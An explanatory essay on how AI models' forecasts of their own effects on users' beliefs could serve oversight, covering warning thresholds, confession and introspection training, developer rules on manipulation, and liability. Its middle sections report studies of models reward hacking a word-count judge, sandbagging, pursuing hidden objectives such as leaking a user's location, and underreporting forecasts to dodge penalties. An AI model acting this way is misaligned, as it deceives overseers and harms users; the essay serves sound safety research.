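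Publishing the results is also risky. Moore and colleagues warn that detailed measurements of how people's beliefs change, and realistic simulations of those people, could help someone build a more manipulative system. A dataset that records which of two answers persuaded which people is as useful for training a model to pick the more persuasive answer as for testing a model's predictions.

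## What overseers can do with a model's forecasts of its effects

Researchers test a model's predictions of its own effects to assess the model's knowledge, but overseers could also use those predictions. If a chatbot can predict that a draft reply will make a woman with a bad manager more likely to resign, its developer could use that prediction before the reply is sent or compare it with what users later do. The developer could also be held accountable for ignoring it.

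### A warning before a risky reply

A warning system might use a separate copy of the model to read the conversation and each draft before the chatbot sends it, and to predict how far the user's opinion will move. If the forecast exceeds a cut-off, the system would hold the draft back and either ask for another version or pass it to a person.

GPT-4o's forecasts in PUPPET had a correlation of 0.46 with people's actual belief shifts, which is enough to estimate how useful such a warning would be. Suppose the overseer wants to find the tenth of conversations in which users move furthest towards some harmful belief, and flags the tenth with the highest forecasts. Let X be the forecast and Y the actual shift, each measured in standard deviations from its average. If X and Y follow a joint normal distribution (two bell curves linked by the correlation), then one conversation in ten exceeds 1.28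 on each scale, and the share of the true top tenth that the warning catches is

P(X > 1.28 | Y > 1.28) ≈ 0.30.

Flagging conversations at random would catch 10%. Out of 1,000 conversations, the warning finds 30 of the 100 largest shifts, misses 70 and raises 70 false alarms. The overseer can catch more by flagging more:

| Conversations flagged, out of 1,000 | Largest 100 shifts caught | False alarms |
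|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 200 | 48 | 152 |
| 500 | 81 | 419 |

Whether this is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged draft. The 152 false alarms use a little computing time if the chatbot just writes a second version, but they make the system very expensive if a person has to read each one. To catch half of the largest shifts with only 100 flags, the forecasts would need a correlation of about 0.74.

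The warning catches a smaller share of rarer events. If the overseer flags the top 1% of forecasts to find the top 1% of shifts, the same calculation gives a catch rate of about 11%. The forecasts still do better than existing ways of rating manipulative text. The best of those had a correlation of 0.14 with the size of the shift, which would catch about 15% of the top 10% of shifts.

Real belief shifts don't follow a bell curve. Shen and colleagues report a median shift near zero and an average change of 15.7 points, whereas a bell curve with the same spread would give an average change of about 18. So more people barely changed their beliefs than a bell curve implies, and a few changed theirs a great deal. A bell curve also requires a shift about 29 points above average to reach the top tenth, which is impossible for someone who starts at 90 out of 100.

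The correlation also describes all the conversations together, while a warning depends on how accurate the forecasts are at the extremes. The true catch rate could be higher or lower than 30%, and anyone with the individual forecasts and ratings could calculate it directly. In practice it would probably be lower, because a warning has to come before the user replies, and GPT-4o made its forecasts afterwards.

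A large shift isn't necessarily harmful. Draft B might change the woman's plans a lot, from resigning tomorrow to looking for another job first. The forecast therefore has to specify which belief or action it concerns, and the warning should depend on the difference between drafts.

### A record to compare with later effects

Forecasts are more useful for groups than for individuals, because models predict average effects much better than individual ones. Suppose a developer is about to release an update and has the new model forecast its effect on users who are thinking of resigning. The model predicts that they will end up 2 points more willing to resign than users of the old version. The developer then randomly assigns 2,000 users to each version and measures a difference of 6 points. If responses vary as much as they did in PUPPET, the random error in that difference is only about 0.7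 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap between forecast and result. Either the new model behaves differently from what it predicted or people react differently, and the developer has reason to investigate before continuing the release.

A forecast that reaches the user can change what she does, so overseers have to record more than the forecast and the outcome. Kim's essay *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* recommends recording whether anyone disclosed the system's judgement, what action followed, how long the user was exposed to it, and whether the system adapted to her responses. Where ethical, researchers should also compare three conditions: the system makes a judgement but nobody sees it, the user sees it but nobody acts on it, and the system acts on it.

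Kim also suggests letting some people reject or postpone a judgement, which protects them and provides evidence of the system's influence. For example, a chatbot might conclude that a user is anxious. If users who can reject that conclusion describe themselves as anxious less often than users who can't, part of the chatbot's apparent accuracy came from its influence.

### Whether the forecasts can be trusted

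A model's forecast may be wrong because the model misjudges the user or itself, as when models estimate that they behave harmfully much less often than a generic AI agent. Comparing forecasts with measured effects will expose such errors, at least on average.

Forecasts that the model has adapted to its reader are harder to deal with. A forecast is itself an output that the overseer will react to. The overseer may retrain a model that predicts "This reply will make her more dependent on me," but probably not one that predicts "This reply will reassure her." A model trained on approval could learn to give favorable forecasts, whether or not it predicts the overseer's reaction.

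Penalizing a model for forecasting large effects gives it an incentive to underreport them. Suppose a developer deducts reward whenever the model forecasts that a draft will shift a user's opinion by more than 20 points. The model can avoid the penalty by writing a milder draft, as the developer intends, or by sending the same draft and forecasting 18 points instead of 25. The developer sees fewer warnings either way, so it has to keep measuring real users' opinions in a random sample of conversations to tell which happened. If warnings fall by half but the measured shifts stay the same, training has changed the model's forecasts but not its influence on users.

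As a precaution, overseers can have a different model make the forecasts. They can also reward the answer and the report separately, so that reporting a problem doesn't reduce the model's reward.

### Training models to report on themselves

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately from task performance. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to follow its answer with a *confession*, which lists what a good answer should have done and whether this one did it. The confession earns reward only for honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps the reward it got by cheating and earns a second reward for admitting it.

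They argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the second reward. If a model has a 10% chance of passing a programming problem's tests properly and a 50% chance of fooling them, training will favour cheating. If a false confession would also fool its judge half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can point to the line of code where it cheated.

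In one experiment, a model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting such failures in the answers, but the accuracy of the model's confessions, which the same judge scored, rose to nearly 100%. Training also made the model more likely to admit to bad behaviour on most other tests. The apparent exception was a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing badly, in which the model often admitted to giving wrong answers without saying that it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

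A small amount of training can have a similar effect on a model told to keep a secret. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples of an assistant answering a factual question, rightly or wrongly, and then truthfully saying whether its answer was correct. They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address while planning her day trip, and told it to keep that objective confidential.

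They scored the model's answers to a direct question about hidden objectives with the F1 score, which is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

*Recall* is the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted, and *precision* is the share of its admissions that were true. The original model scored 0 because it never admitted anything. The trained model scored 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. The training made the model admit its hidden objectives more often, but it still carried them out as successfully as before.

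These objectives were written in the model's instructions, where it could read them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the harder case of habits acquired in training, which aren't written anywhere. They made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as playing down fire risks. They trained one small set of extra weights, the *introspection adapter*, that makes any of these versions describe its habit when asked. An overseer can attach the same adapter to a new version whose habits nobody knows.

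The main test used 56 models with hidden habits, such as sycophancy, which other researchers had trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator using the adapter made ten guesses about each model, and at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models gave at least some correct descriptions of their habits.

The failures matter to anyone hoping to rely on such reports:

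- One model had learned 52 habits that exploited flaws in a reward model. The adapter brought out 16 of them, compared with 2 without it, but the model never stated the goal behind them, which was to score well with the reward model.
- Two models secretly sandbagged. With the adapter, 33.0% of their responses mentioned something like sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of responses from comparable models that didn't sandbag. A single such response therefore only about doubles the odds.
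- The adapter worked less well on habits that were already in the model on which it was trained. For one habit, giving glowing feedback to Anthropic's researchers but not to other people, and another, faking solutions to programming problems, correct reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10%.

A later paper, *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), writes a retrained model's weights as

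θ = θ₀ + τ,

where θ₀ is the original model and τ is what the retraining changed. The aim is for the model to put the effect of τ into words. The paper's example of a good answer is "I became more likely to agree with the user's stated opinion", which is roughly what OpenAI needed to hear about GPT-4o in April 2025.

All this work concerns a model's conduct, but to predict its own effects a model must also predict how people will react. Researchers who give a model a habit know the right description of it, and a judge can check a confession against the transcript, but nobody can check a forecast of a user's reaction until the user has reacted. Honesty training also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to fail to confess when they had been confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose, and a model that misjudges a user is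 confused in the same way. They add that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about and still leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

### Rules that already ask for foresight

Some developers have written rules about influence, and one of these rules comes close to requiring a model to predict its own effects. Anthropic trains Claude on what it calls a constitution, last updated in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as an attempt to teach the chatbot how to think and not only what to do. The constitution defines manipulation as influencing people by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. If Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or expects the person would be upset to learn about it, the constitution treats that as "a red flag for manipulation".

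To apply this test to draft A, Claude would have to predict how the woman would feel if she learned that it called resigning a good idea because she would enjoy hearing that. She would probably be angry, so the draft fails. But a model that wrongly predicts she wouldn't mind will see no red flag. The test also covers only what Claude is *trying* to do, so it could miss a habit of flattery that involves no prediction.

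OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Its summary says that models should avoid steering users to serve an agenda. A model could follow this rule without forecasting anything if it never had an agenda.

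In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The company, not the model, has to predict these effects. A chatbot whose flattery led millions of people to quit their jobs might never reach the threshold, because nobody would be misusing it.

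The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess their most capable models for four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They have to evaluate the model, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office.

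| Rule | Who has to look ahead | What it asks | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude, in each conversation | Treat influence that would upset the person if she knew of it as a warning sign | Tests of what models write |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI and its models | No targeted or large-scale manipulation, and no steering with an agenda | Tests of what models write |
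| Google DeepMind's threshold | The company | Find out whether misuse of the model could cause severe harm | The company's own tests |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign | Assess and limit the risk of harmful manipulation | Reports to the AI Office |

Publishing a rule at least lets outsiders test whether a model follows it. Anthropic says its constitution lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended, and OpenAI has released prompts it used to check whether models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI admits in the Model Spec that its deployed models don't yet fully reflect it.

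*SpecEval* (2025) measured compliance for 16 models from six companies, using a judge model to decide whether each response followed a given rule. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on the constitution Anthropic had at the time. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but did worse on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. In these comparisons the judge came from the same company as the model it judged, so the two may share blind spots. The models and Anthropic's rules have since changed.

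A more basic problem is that the judge sees only text, and ratings of how manipulative a text is barely correlate with how much it changes people's beliefs. A model could therefore score well on a rule about manipulation and still change many people's minds in ways they would resent. None of the four rules requires a developer to record a model's forecasts of its effects and compare them with what people went on to believe or do.

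### Responsibility for a foreseen harm

Such a record would matter most after something had gone wrong. In many legal systems, negligence depends partly on whether a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen the harm. The AI Act similarly defines the risks of the most capable models partly by their "reasonably foreseeable negative effects". A developer's claim that it couldn't have known what its chatbot would do to people is weaker if the chatbot had predicted it.

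A warning about one user is weak evidence that a developer knowingly accepted a harm, because at the accuracy measured so far about 70 of every 100 such warnings would be false. A developer that flagged a tenth of a million daily conversations would also record 100,000 warnings a day, so after almost any harm someone could find a warning that had come true. A forecast of an average effect is much better evidence. Suppose a developer's tests predict that draft A will lead to 300 more resignations than draft B among every 10,000 users, similar forecasts have proved accurate before, and draft B costs no more to send. If the developer still releases the model that sends draft A, it has knowingly accepted those resignations.

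For a forecast to count against a developer, someone must also have read it, or at least had good reason to ask for it. A prediction that no one has extracted from a model's internal state doesn't give the developer notice the way a memo on a manager's desk would. But if only written forecasts counted, developers would be safest if they never requested any, and a developer that looked for harm would face more liability than a competitor that didn't.

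The law could avoid this by judging developers on what a reasonable developer would have found out. Asking a model to forecast the effects of two drafts takes very little effort, so as the forecasts become more accurate, a developer that never asked will find it harder to plead ignorance. Regulators could also count an honest record in a developer's favour if the developer acted on what it learned. OpenAI similarly rewards a model's confession without punishing what the model confesses to, but a developer would still be held responsible for the harm.
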